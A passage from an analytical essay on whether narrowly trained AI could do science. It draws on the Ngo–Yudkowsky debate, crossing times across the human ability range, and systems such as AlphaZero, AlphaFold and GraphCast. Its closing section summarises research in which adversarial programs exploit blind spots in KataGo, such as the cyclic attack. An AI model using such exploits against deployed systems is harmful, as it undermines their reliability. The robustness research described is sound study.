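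Ngo also expected that an agent trained on short tasks would be unable to keep track of long ones. Yudkowsky replied that the language model Transformer-XL, as he remembered it, was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then handled about 4,000. Ngo found a tenfold extension unsurprising and said a hundredfold one would surprise him a little. The length of the training tasks thus doesn't reliably limit how long a system can work.

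Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about where hypotheses come from. Ngo described two pictures of discovery. In one, a scientist works deliberately towards a goal, choosing and testing hypotheses. In the other, progress depends on flashes of insight from pattern-matching that has little to do with consequences in the world. Yudkowsky said the first picture was true and the second false. He argued that insights come to people who were looking in sensible places, and that even their intuitions were shaped by past success and failure, much as adults walk without planning because they learned by falling over as babies.

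Ngo agreed that the first picture is probably closer to the truth for human scientists, but wondered whether this is because evolution did so little to prepare people for science. He pointed out that a sports coach chooses what to practise, but most of a player's improvement comes from practice that trains their intuitions. A scientific AI might similarly have excellent intuitions while people choose the direction of its research. Yudkowsky's account of trained intuition is compatible with this, because a network can learn from records of success and failure without setting the goals itself.

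Yudkowsky's example of a task that needs deep thought was inventing nanomachinery, machines built to atomic precision. He expected it to require new abstract concepts, new ways of representing problems, and a willingness to discard the assumptions behind earlier answers and even behind the earlier questions. The inventor would also have to work in unfamiliar domains where simulating a billion practice examples would take too much computation. He asked why a system this powerful would not also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

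Ngo found this fairly persuasive, and agreed that a system like AlphaFold does only a small part of the work because it can't invent such concepts or do anything with them. But Ngo expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems, for example by training one to produce simulations for another. Yudkowsky objected that if there are too few samples to train a system, there are also too few to train another system to generate more. That is true when samples are the only source of information. In chemistry, researchers can also calculate new examples from the equations of quantum mechanics, though the computation required rises steeply with the size of the molecule.

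They also disagreed about whether inventors need deep principles. Ngo suggested that people had built early engines without needing them, and Yudkowsky answered that steam engines did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat. The history partly supports both views. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, but James Watt's much more efficient design, from the 1760s, drew on measurements of heat. Tinkering can therefore produce a first version of some technologies, but it is less likely to do so for a machine whose parts are too small to see or adjust by hand.

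Yudkowsky could not absolutely rule out a scientist that has 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He compared predicting this to guessing in 2014 that self-driving cars would come before AI mastered Go. Driving had seemed the easier problem, but the rarest 0.1% of driving conditions were hard to handle with shallow methods. The example also casts doubt on the ordering from proofs to nanomachines, which rests mostly on how much thought each task seems to need, because such impressions had been wrong about Go and driving.

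### What chimpanzees suggest

Humans can build aqueducts and spacecraft, even though evolution didn't select them for building either, and chimpanzees can't build anything comparable. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that humans have a core of general intelligence that chimpanzees lack. If science depends on that core, a scientific AI would need it too.

In his document, Ngo argued that human and chimp brains differ less dramatically, because they are very similar and the two lines separated too recently for evolution to have produced a fundamentally new way of thinking. He named three differences that might explain what sets humans apart. Human brains are larger, by a factor of three or four as he recalled. Humans also have small adaptations of attention and motivation, such as infants' interest in language and mimicry, that help them learn from others, and they grow up in a rich culture.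 Chimps may have fairly general intelligence too, but nothing directs it towards technology.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in AI abilities. Pope compares the speeds of learning and evolution. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, unless the species has culture. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than through evolution. This estimate is very rough because it relies on the assumption that one update in a brain adds at least as much information as one generation of natural selection.

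Pope concludes that humans became so versatile because each generation improved and widened the "training data" for the next, rather than because of a small change to the brain. This fits how uneven human abilities are, even though human brains are much alike. Almost everyone learns to talk, but people without schooling can't do long division, and few people with schooling can do research in topology. If he is right, an AI should not suddenly become general unless its training data also becomes broader. That makes a narrow chemistry system more plausible, at least if its developers train it only on chemistry.

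Yudkowsky replied to Ngo that he had a more detailed picture of what networks like GPT-3 lacked, but wouldn't describe it in public because a correct list could help someone build AGI. As a result, nobody else can check the list. He also argued more generally in a chat that if human history had a threshold such as culture, we should expect odd thresholds in the history of AI too, even if they are different. Ngo answered that AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so they can't make the same leap later, and that people will do whatever the machines can't yet do.

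Greater reliability, like culture, could produce a leap. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on Ngo's document, suggested that making fewer errors per step could make a mind much better at long chains of reasoning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step argument without error about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. The more reliable system might seem from the outside to have crossed a threshold, even though it uses no new kind of thinking.

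Nate Soares of MIRI also mentions the cultural explanation in *A central AI alignment problem*, but does not argue against it there. Steven Byrnes defends the possibility of a sudden jump in *Sharp Left Turn discourse* (2025), but he too thinks human evolution is not a great analogy for AGI.

There is little direct evidence about what chimps could do with better preparation. Ngo predicted that chimps with human-like adaptations for cultural learning, raised in a culture as rich as ours, could do many manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He cited Washoe, a chimp researchers raised much like a child and taught some sign language. He found the results moderately impressive but very uncertain, because people have tried this only a handful of times and probably favour positive findings. He thought feral children would make a fairer comparison with ordinary chimps, but abuse or earlier disabilities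 may also have affected those children.

If a few changes in attention let a chimp learn nearly anything a culture can teach, the chimp becomes more general by Chollet's definition, even if its underlying way of thinking stays the same. Ngo's explanation would then imply that general intelligence, by that definition, is easy to add to a brain. That would suggest that a broadly trained AI is hard to keep narrow, though a network trained only on molecules might not be.

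On Ngo's account, chimpanzees lack only the right adaptations for science, which supports his claim that a chimp specialised for it could outdo human researchers. Yudkowsky thought specialising the chimp would not supply the part of the mind that science needs. He did allow that a superintelligence could load chimps with specialist knowledge they were "not generally intelligent enough to learn themselves".

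That exception resembles gradient descent, which can also load a network with knowledge that the finished network could not have acquired alone. Where examples are plentiful, as with protein structures, training may therefore produce something like a specialised chimp. The comparison is weaker for open scientific problems, because training has no answers to load and the network must be able to find them itself.

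Ngo also applied the chimp comparison to the opposite kind of transfer, and thought acting in the world would be about as hard for an AI trained only to answer questions as learning science is for chimps. Barnes doubted this because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimps and doing science. Her objection seems strong for an AI that answers questions about the whole world, since an AI that could predict the results of many possible actions would need only a way of choosing among them. It is weaker for one that predicts only chemical reactions.

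### Many specialists or one general system

Hanson, who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected AI to develop as a large collection of separately built skills. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes intelligence as many tools, none of them fully general, and attributes human uniqueness to several modest improvements in the brain. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away. The researcher Luke Muehlhauser quotes his argument that in 60 years of AI research, the high-level design of systems had made only a modest difference to their performance.

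The success of language models counts heavily against Hanson's view that every skill needs separate work, which would make narrow scientific ability the normal result of AI research. Yudkowsky admitted that in their debate he had concentrated on AI that improves itself and overlooked the more boring possibility that a lot more computing power would bring rapid progress and wide generalisation. Hanson's point about design has held up better, since much of the progress came from making similar networks larger.

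*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a different way to get general ability from specialists. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a task, one of which is developing new services. Chemists might use one system to predict yields, another to suggest molecules and a third to plan how to make them. If they needed an ability that none of these systems had, the development service would build a new system that had it. The collection could then become general even though no single service was.

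Drexler separates the ability to learn from the competence that learning produces, much as Chollet does. He thinks a specialist system can have broad knowledge of the world and still focus on one task, and that a translation program works better if it has extensive knowledge of what it is translating. He also allows that developing general intelligence might require human-like learning. His proposal therefore supports specialised use more clearly than it supports narrow training.

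In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), two years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo called the proposal's ideas important but was sceptical of many of its conclusions. Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) quotes several objections that appear to be Ngo's: many complex tasks don't divide neatly into parts, merging services that need similar abilities may be more efficient, and combining specialists to solve a new problem seems to require a broad understanding of the world. The last objection is close to what Yudkowsky later told Ngo about science. For example, a research director who understands none of the specialists' work would not know which of them to ask.

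Shah, whom Hanson also quotes, expected collections of services to arrive first, but thought a single system trained on a whole task would eventually outperform them. This had already happened in computer vision and language processing. Hanson replied that Marx and Engels had expected capitalism to produce a few giant firms, but firms still buy many things from each other and make things themselves mainly when the work needs close coordination. He thought larger AI systems would likewise need more internal structure. That may be true, but internal structure doesn't make the parts independent. The human brain has many specialised areas, and a person can still use them together on an unfamiliar problem.

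How far research divides into services may depend on the kind of research. In his chat with Yudkowsky, Shah suggested an AI assistant that would inspect another neural network, run small experiments on it and label its parts in terms people can understand. This would require detailed knowledge of how networks represent concepts, but perhaps not much general intelligence. Yudkowsky did not deny that such tools might be possible, but he contrasted them with an AI at or above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, which could replace the whole approach with a better one. A collection of narrow tools could speed up a research programme that people had chosen without being able to detect that the programme was a mistake.

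Four years after Drexler's report, Matthew Barnett argued in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* that the report had neglected foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. The report had given him the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. If developers instead make their chemistry, biology and physics services by adapting one general model, many such services could exist without anyone having shown that narrow training can produce them.

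## How wide is the human range?

Ngo's argument that narrow AI is unlikely to stop at human level works only if the human range is small. Yudkowsky said the range was small in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. He wrote that we picture intelligence as a line from the village idiot to Einstein because we deal only with other people in daily life. He thought a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two apart, and he drew a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and a lot of empty space to their right.

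The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because he had reserved that part of the line for things like a computer the size of Jupiter. His essay was mainly about how far intelligence could extend beyond Einstein's. The line had no units or dates, but many readers took the essay to mean that AI would go from the village idiot's level to Einstein's very quickly.

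### Brains, performance and effort

Yudkowsky was measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". He noted that the brains of an Einstein and a village idiot have the same main parts, such as the cerebellum, and he attributed any genetic differences between them to "engine tweaks". But a commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where the essay first appeared, pointed out that a mouse has those parts too, which by the same test would put the mouse next to Einstein.

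Brain size gives a finer measure. Katja Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, puts the standard deviation of human brain size at about 10%, so roughly 95% of people are within two 10% steps of the average. A chimp's brain is about a third the size of ours, which is 11 or 12 steps away (1.1¹¹·⁵ ≈ 3). A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, which is more than 70 steps. People are close together on this measure. But the correlation between brain size and intelligence among people is only about 1/3, so most of the difference between Einstein and the village idiot must have other causes.

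People look much further apart when we measure what they can do. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study of laboratories in which the best researchers were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the largest group. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were probably above average. Large gaps in performance don't require different designs, since the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners with nearly identical bodies.

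Some of the gap in performance between people comes from practice. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, a post on LessWrong, makes this point with Drexler's distinction between competence and the ability to learn. Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, has played for several hours a day since he was five, so his results don't show that he learns much faster than other people. The post also compares the Go champion Lee Sedol, who had played perhaps 50,000 games, with DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which took about a hundred million to reach his level. AlphaGo therefore needed some 2,000 times as much experience, which puts its sample efficiency far below the human range even though its performance was at the top.

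The most useful measure for judging the limits of narrow training is effort, meaning how much work it takes to improve a machine from the level of the least able people to that of the most able. We can't infer this from either of the other measures. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, argues that people will always differ in ability, whether or not brains are easy to improve, because every generation acquires new harmful mutations and natural selection removes them only gradually. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would make it better. A brain-dead person's brain may have almost the same structure as a healthy one, but that doesn't make it easy for an engineer to get from the first to the second.

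Given this caution, Ngo can't infer a small gap in effort from similar brains, nor can his critics infer a large one from the Putnam scores. We have to look instead at how machines crossed the range.

### Crossing times in games

Researchers at AI Impacts estimated how long programs took to progress from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people in several tasks. For each task, they chose a standard for each level and looked up when the best program first met it.

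| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | over 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Recognising images | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The chess estimate uses Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the available points, or about 91% with a lead of 400. A beginner is rated around 800. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a program had reached that level by 1957, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above any rating a person has achieved. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't establish a higher rating.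 The early figures are weak because the 1957 rating comes from a diagram with no stated source, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950.

If the ratings are roughly right, chess programs gained 43 points a year while crossing the human range. The best program in 2020 was rated 3558, a gain of 47 points a year after 2006. Progress did not slow as programs passed the best people, so human level seems to have had no special importance in chess. The range took decades to cross because it was wide compared with the rate of progress.

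Go has no such continuous record, because early programs didn't play in tournaments. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) relies on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987. She puts the end of the crossing in 2017, based on AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May and a later version's 89 wins in 100 games against the version that beat him. If the May version could win at least 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the later one should have won at least half of its games against him. The first Go program dates from 1968, so the crossing took at most 49 years.

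The other games have less exact endpoints. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* cites a televised demonstration and a rise in IBM's share price as part of its evidence for a competent program in 1956. The program Chinook, which never beat Marion Tinsley, took the world title in 1994 when he withdrew because of cancer after six draws. The StarCraft figure, from Korzekwa's *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), ends when DeepMind's AlphaStar defeated a strong professional 5–0, so it covers the range only up to a high professional level.

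Machines crossed the range much faster in the one task that isn't a game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) took its beginner standard from five people, who labelled photographs with a median error rate of 19%. A network beat that in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and by 2015 another had reached 4.5%, slightly better than a trained annotator's 5.1%. The annotators had practised on a few hundred images, so the top of this range is probably much lower than it would be if people competed at the task for a living.

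AI Impacts itself warns that board games may be unrepresentative. Grace thought the ones she studied were similar enough that they "could easily all be exceptions", and noted that machines had crossed the human range quickly in arithmetic and some narrow perceptual tasks. Selection is also a problem, because developers often test their programs only against experts. Partly for this reason, the student project *AI Performance on Human Tasks* largely gave up trying to collect more crossing times.

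Grace suggested that a general AI might respond to extra hardware better than chess programs did. Chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles, so gaining 2,000 points would take 33 to 67 doublings. She guessed from the link between brain size and intelligence that doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300 points, in which case the same gain would take seven doublings. She called this calculation very rough, and it assumes that adding brain tissue would cause as much improvement as the correlation among people suggests.

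The post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* considers whether chess takes people so long to master because our brains evolved for other things. It compares a chess player to a child with a powerful computer that can run only Minecraft, who has to build a calculator out of blocks in the game. Small differences in how well people build that calculator could produce large differences in chess ability. But driving uses sight and movement, which brains did evolve for, and in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

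The post favors the explanation that the human range is enormous. Suppose a chimp scores 20 on some scale, the village idiot 50 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimp and continues at the same speed, it will reach the village idiot seven and a half years later and then take more than 37 years to reach Einstein. The numbers are invented, but they show that the village idiot can be far above a chimp and still far below Einstein. Such a wide range would also be alarming, because evolution produced it quickly, which suggests that intelligence is easy to increase once some threshold has been passed.

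### From school word problems to open problems

Mathematics is a newer test than chess and closer to science. In October 2021, a month before the main chats between Ngo and Yudkowsky appeared, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school word problems. A typical problem takes several steps of simple arithmetic, and even the largest language models did badly on them.

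In December 2023, *TinyGSM* reported that a model with only 1.3 billion weights, plus a second model to choose among its answers, scored above 80% on the same test, a score the largest models could not reach two years earlier. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

Within six months, AI models began solving research problems. On January 4, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved one of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that it did so "more or less autonomously", according to the news site The Decoder. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had been open for 80 years. In Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), the mathematician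 Daniel Litt calls it the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that maintain proof-checking software endorsed the proof the day after its announcement.

Language models therefore took about four years and two months to go from failing school problems to solving an open problem, and five years and one month to reach the Riemann hypothesis. That is about a tenth of the time chess took, and at most a sixth of the time for Go. The last part was the fastest, with 45 months between school word problems and an Olympiad gold medal, and 16 between the medal and the Riemann hypothesis.

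The comparison makes progress in mathematics look faster relative to chess because the two periods start at different points. The chess period starts with the first complete program and covers several generations of methods. The mathematics period covers only language models, although computers had been proving theorems since the 1950s. Counted from then, mathematics took longer than chess. Five years of language models also used far more money and computing power than decades of chess programming, so a short time doesn't necessarily mean a small effort.

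The end point is uncertain as well. Solving a famous problem doesn't show that a system is better than the best mathematicians across the subject, so it is more like Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov than like Rybka's rating. In January 2026, The Decoder reported that in one database, AI attempts at Erdős problems succeeded only 1 or 2% of the time, mostly on the easier ones. And Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis. But if we apply the same looser standard to chess and count only up to Deep Blue's victory, chess still took 40 years.

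Many people expected AI to take much longer to cross the upper part of the range. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the site Metaculus for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July, and 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't update their forecasts regularly, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Even so, a system that had just solved an 80-year-old problem was much closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis than almost anyone thought.

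### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025, before any of the research results, a user on X wrote that the main lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In the 2022 chat, he had conceded only that the range seemed a little broader than he used to think.

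He also defended part of his record, saying this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had made a clear bet against him, and that he had won it. He apparently meant a bet with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about how soon AI would win gold at the Olympiad. He added that the crossing had so far taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

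Several people on LessWrong were puzzled by the concession because they had understood the chart to be about the space above Einstein. Yudkowsky explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein". He was not retracting his claim about the space above Einstein. He also did not say that human brains differ more than he had thought, or that a model that seems as clever as a person has the same kind of intelligence.

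If we accept his dates, language models went from the level of the village idiot in 2024 to the Riemann hypothesis in about two and a half years. That is slower than the rise over weeks or hours that he described in his 2008 debate with Hanson, but faster than the progress in any of the games. But the starting point refers to general ability and the endpoint to mathematics alone, so we can't use the figure to estimate how long the whole range will take.

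### The pull of human text

One explanation for the slow crossing is that language models learn from people. In the same LessWrong discussion, a participant argued that pretraining takes a model from random weights to roughly human level in a single training run because the internet supplies a vast number of examples of ordinary human thinking. The participant argued that progress then slows because going further requires examples of better thinking, which are scarce, and believed this was roughly Yudkowsky's own view.

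We can see how the pull works from what pretraining rewards. Suppose 70% of the texts that answer a certain question get it right and 30% make the same mistake. If the model gives probability *q* to the right answer, its average loss is

*L* = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest when *q* = 0.7. Perfect training on this text therefore produces a model that makes the mistake 30% of the time, just as the writers do. If the model instead knew the truth and always gave it, its loss would be higher.

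This doesn't confine a model to the level of the average writer. If someone samples a hundred answers to the question, the most common one will almost always be right. One model can also combine knowledge from thousands of specialists. And some text is harder to predict than to write. A chemist can report the result of an experiment by reading an instrument, but a model has to know some chemistry to predict it. The pull is strongest where most writers are wrong, or where nobody has written down the reasoning. Mathematicians, for example, publish finished proofs and usually leave out the months of failed attempts.

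Better data can be made, but it takes work. *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the improvement of models' knowledge as piecemeal and laborious. That fits the explanation, though it doesn't show that the difficulty begins at human level. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that the difficulty doesn't begin there, because on most measures performance had kept rising steadily with the logarithm of computing power, with no bend at human level. On that view, each equal gain in performance takes several times as much computing power as the one before, both below and above human level.

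The pull toward human level also depends on the training data, and broadly trained systems are the most exposed to it. A network trained on measured reactions learns to predict what molecules do, and its errors come from the instruments and the choice of experiments rather than from chemists' mistaken beliefs. So if human text slows language models near human level, that is no reason to expect a chemistry system trained from random weights to slow down there.

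### Does reinforcement learning remove it?

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a correct proof earns the same reward whether or not a person would have written it. The training no longer favours human mistakes, and the scoring sets no limit at human level.

Even simple checking can raise a model's performance above what it reaches by imitation. Cobbe and colleagues had a model write many solutions to each problem and trained a second model, a verifier, to pick the one most likely to be right, which improved scores significantly. In *TinyGSM*, fine-tuning a small model on solutions written by the much larger GPT-3.5 raised its score from 44.6% to 68.2%. Adding a verifier trained on 7,000 real problems took the score past 80% and closed the gap with GPT-3.5. This method is selection rather than reinforcement learning, but both rely on the fact that recognising a good answer can be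 easier than producing one.

Go provides a more direct test. Imitating human games gave the first AlphaGo a useful start, and it then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind later trained a version entirely through self-play, without human games, and it won 89 out of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 363 points.

Open problems in mathematics are harder to start on, because a system that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten thousand attempts give a 63% chance if *p* is one in 10,000, but only about a one in 100,000 chance if *p* is one in a billion. Pretraining on human text raises *p* from almost zero to a useful level, and each success then makes slightly harder problems reachable. Human data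 can therefore set a system's starting ability without limiting how far it improves.

The record in mathematics fits this account. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was the first prominent model to rely heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning, and models later went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann hypothesis in sixteen months. Computing power and pretraining improved over the same period, so we can't credit reinforcement learning with all of the gain. But a strong pull towards human level should have slowed progress near the top of the human range, and progress sped up there.

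*A Bear Case*, a set of forecasts from 2025, predicted that reinforcement learning would not generalise much beyond domains where answers are easy to check, and that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to mathematics being solved. The second forecast now looks much too pessimistic. The results in mathematics don't settle the first, because a computer can easily check a formal proof.

In most of science, checking an attempt takes longer. If a computer checks one attempt a second, 10,000 attempts take less than three hours. If each attempt is a chemical experiment that takes a day, a laboratory running one at a time needs about 27 years. Researchers can run experiments in parallel or replace some of them with simulations, but a simulation is only as accurate as the theory behind it. If people score the attempts, the pull may return in another form, because they can't reliably reward a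 hypothesis whose merits they don't see.

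## How far have systems trained on a single domain gone?

A network trained from random weights on one kind of data does not learn from human writing, so that writing cannot keep it near human level. In a few domains, most clearly board games, protein structure and weather, such networks have become far better than people, or better than the best programs experts had written by hand, while being unable to do anything else.

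### Games, proteins and weather

AlphaZero used no human examples at all. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess). Its network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search procedure then tries out continuations, concentrating on the moves the network favours, and arrives at better move probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result *z*. Gradient descent then lowers the loss

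*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖².

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, and the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search found. The third keeps the weights *θ* small. A better network improves the next search, and the results of that search improve the network again.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program already far stronger than any person, after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it relied much less on search and much more on its neural network's evaluation of positions.

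Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the chess network can't play Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with showing that a program can be both general and strong, but only the training method is general. This makes AlphaZero a good example of Chollet's distinction between a general learning process and the narrow skill program it produces.

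KataGo is a later program trained in much the same way. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 (信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金*, 2026). But in the deciding game Shin had a two-stone handicap in his favor and five hours to think, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds. Go players used to guess that a top professional would need a handicap of about three stones to beat a perfect player. If that is roughly right, KataGo may be close to perfect play, in which case we can't use Go to learn how much further narrow training could have gone.

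AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Nielsen (2023), in *How is AI impacting science?*, called it the biggest success of AI in science so far. DeepMind trained it mainly on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over five decades. Given a new protein, the system looks up related proteins in other species. If changes at one position tend to accompany changes at another, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues into atomic coordinates, then refines them by feeding its output back in as input.

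In a blind contest that year, teams had to predict structures that laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's typical error for a protein's backbone was about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's error was nearly three times as large. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. Boltz-2, which researchers at MIT and the company Recursion released in 2025, also estimates how tightly a drug candidate binds to its target.

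DeepMind trained its weather model GraphCast (2023) on 39 years of atmospheric records. GraphCast uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead. It repeats this step 40 times, using its own predictions as input, to produce a ten-day forecast. The model has only about 37 million weights and produces that forecast in less than a minute on one chip. It was more accurate than the leading physics-based forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The Centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and the American weather agency NOAA put a model based on GraphCast into service that December.

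GraphCast depends more on human science than AlphaZero does. No one programmed the equations of fluid motion into its network, but those equations shaped its training data, which came from a physics model that fills the gaps between observations. Each forecast also starts from an estimate of the current weather made in a similar way.

These cases are very clear evidence that gradient descent can produce extremely strong narrow abilities. They are weaker evidence of how high those abilities can reach on the human scale. In Go, systems have surpassed every human player. But nobody folds proteins in their head, and human forecasters had relied on computers for decades. The least and most intelligent people would both score near zero on these tasks unaided, so "superhuman" in those domains means better than other software or close to a laboratory measurement.

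### Why these domains?

All three had plenty of training examples. AlphaZero generated its own, since a computer can simulate chess perfectly with very little computation. It trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions. AlphaFold's examples were much more expensive. If a typical structure cost a laboratory $100,000 to measure, the 170,000 in its training data cost about $17 billion, nearly all of which governments and charities had spent for other reasons.

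Each domain also had a score that a computer could calculate, such as the result of a game or the distance between predicted and measured atoms. People had chosen the questions in advance, deciding, for example, that the shape of a protein was worth knowing and that a list of coordinates would count as an answer.

Few scientific problems are like this. The essay *why arent there more alphafolds*, based on a 2026 talk, is about why AlphaFold is one of only a handful of such successes. Suppose we wanted a network that predicts which drugs will slow Alzheimer's disease. Very few drugs have worked, each trial takes years, and nobody can simulate an ageing brain accurately. A network trained only on past trials would have little to learn from.

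Human researchers have no more trials to learn from than the network does, but they can draw on knowledge of chemistry, genetics and other diseases. General ability should help most when examples are scarce like this, since a broad learner can use what it knows from other fields. For the same reason, Yudkowsky thought narrow systems would fail at nanomachinery, where tests are expensive and accurate simulation is even harder. Developers can make more domains suitable for narrow systems by building new simulators or automatic checkers, as they have for language models specialised in mathematics, but each domain needs its own.

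### Blind spots in superhuman Go

Go should be an easy place for a narrow system to become reliable. The rules never change, and in self-play the program faces an opponent trying to exploit its mistakes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, purely to beat a frozen copy of it. The adversary could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights.

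The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hand-written rule and trained another adversary, which found the cyclic attack. It got KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then captured the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at 99% until one move before the capture.

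The cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. Visits measure how much KataGo searches before it moves. At ten million visits, which took more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he used it to win over 90% of his games against a top KataGo bot online, and he also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

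KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. This nearly eliminated losses to the original adversary, but with further training the adversary's win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair further in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with a stronger one that trained the attacker and the defender in turn over nine rounds. The table gives the win rates of new attackers, including figures from two of the team's summaries, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

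| Repaired program | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift": KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
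| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |

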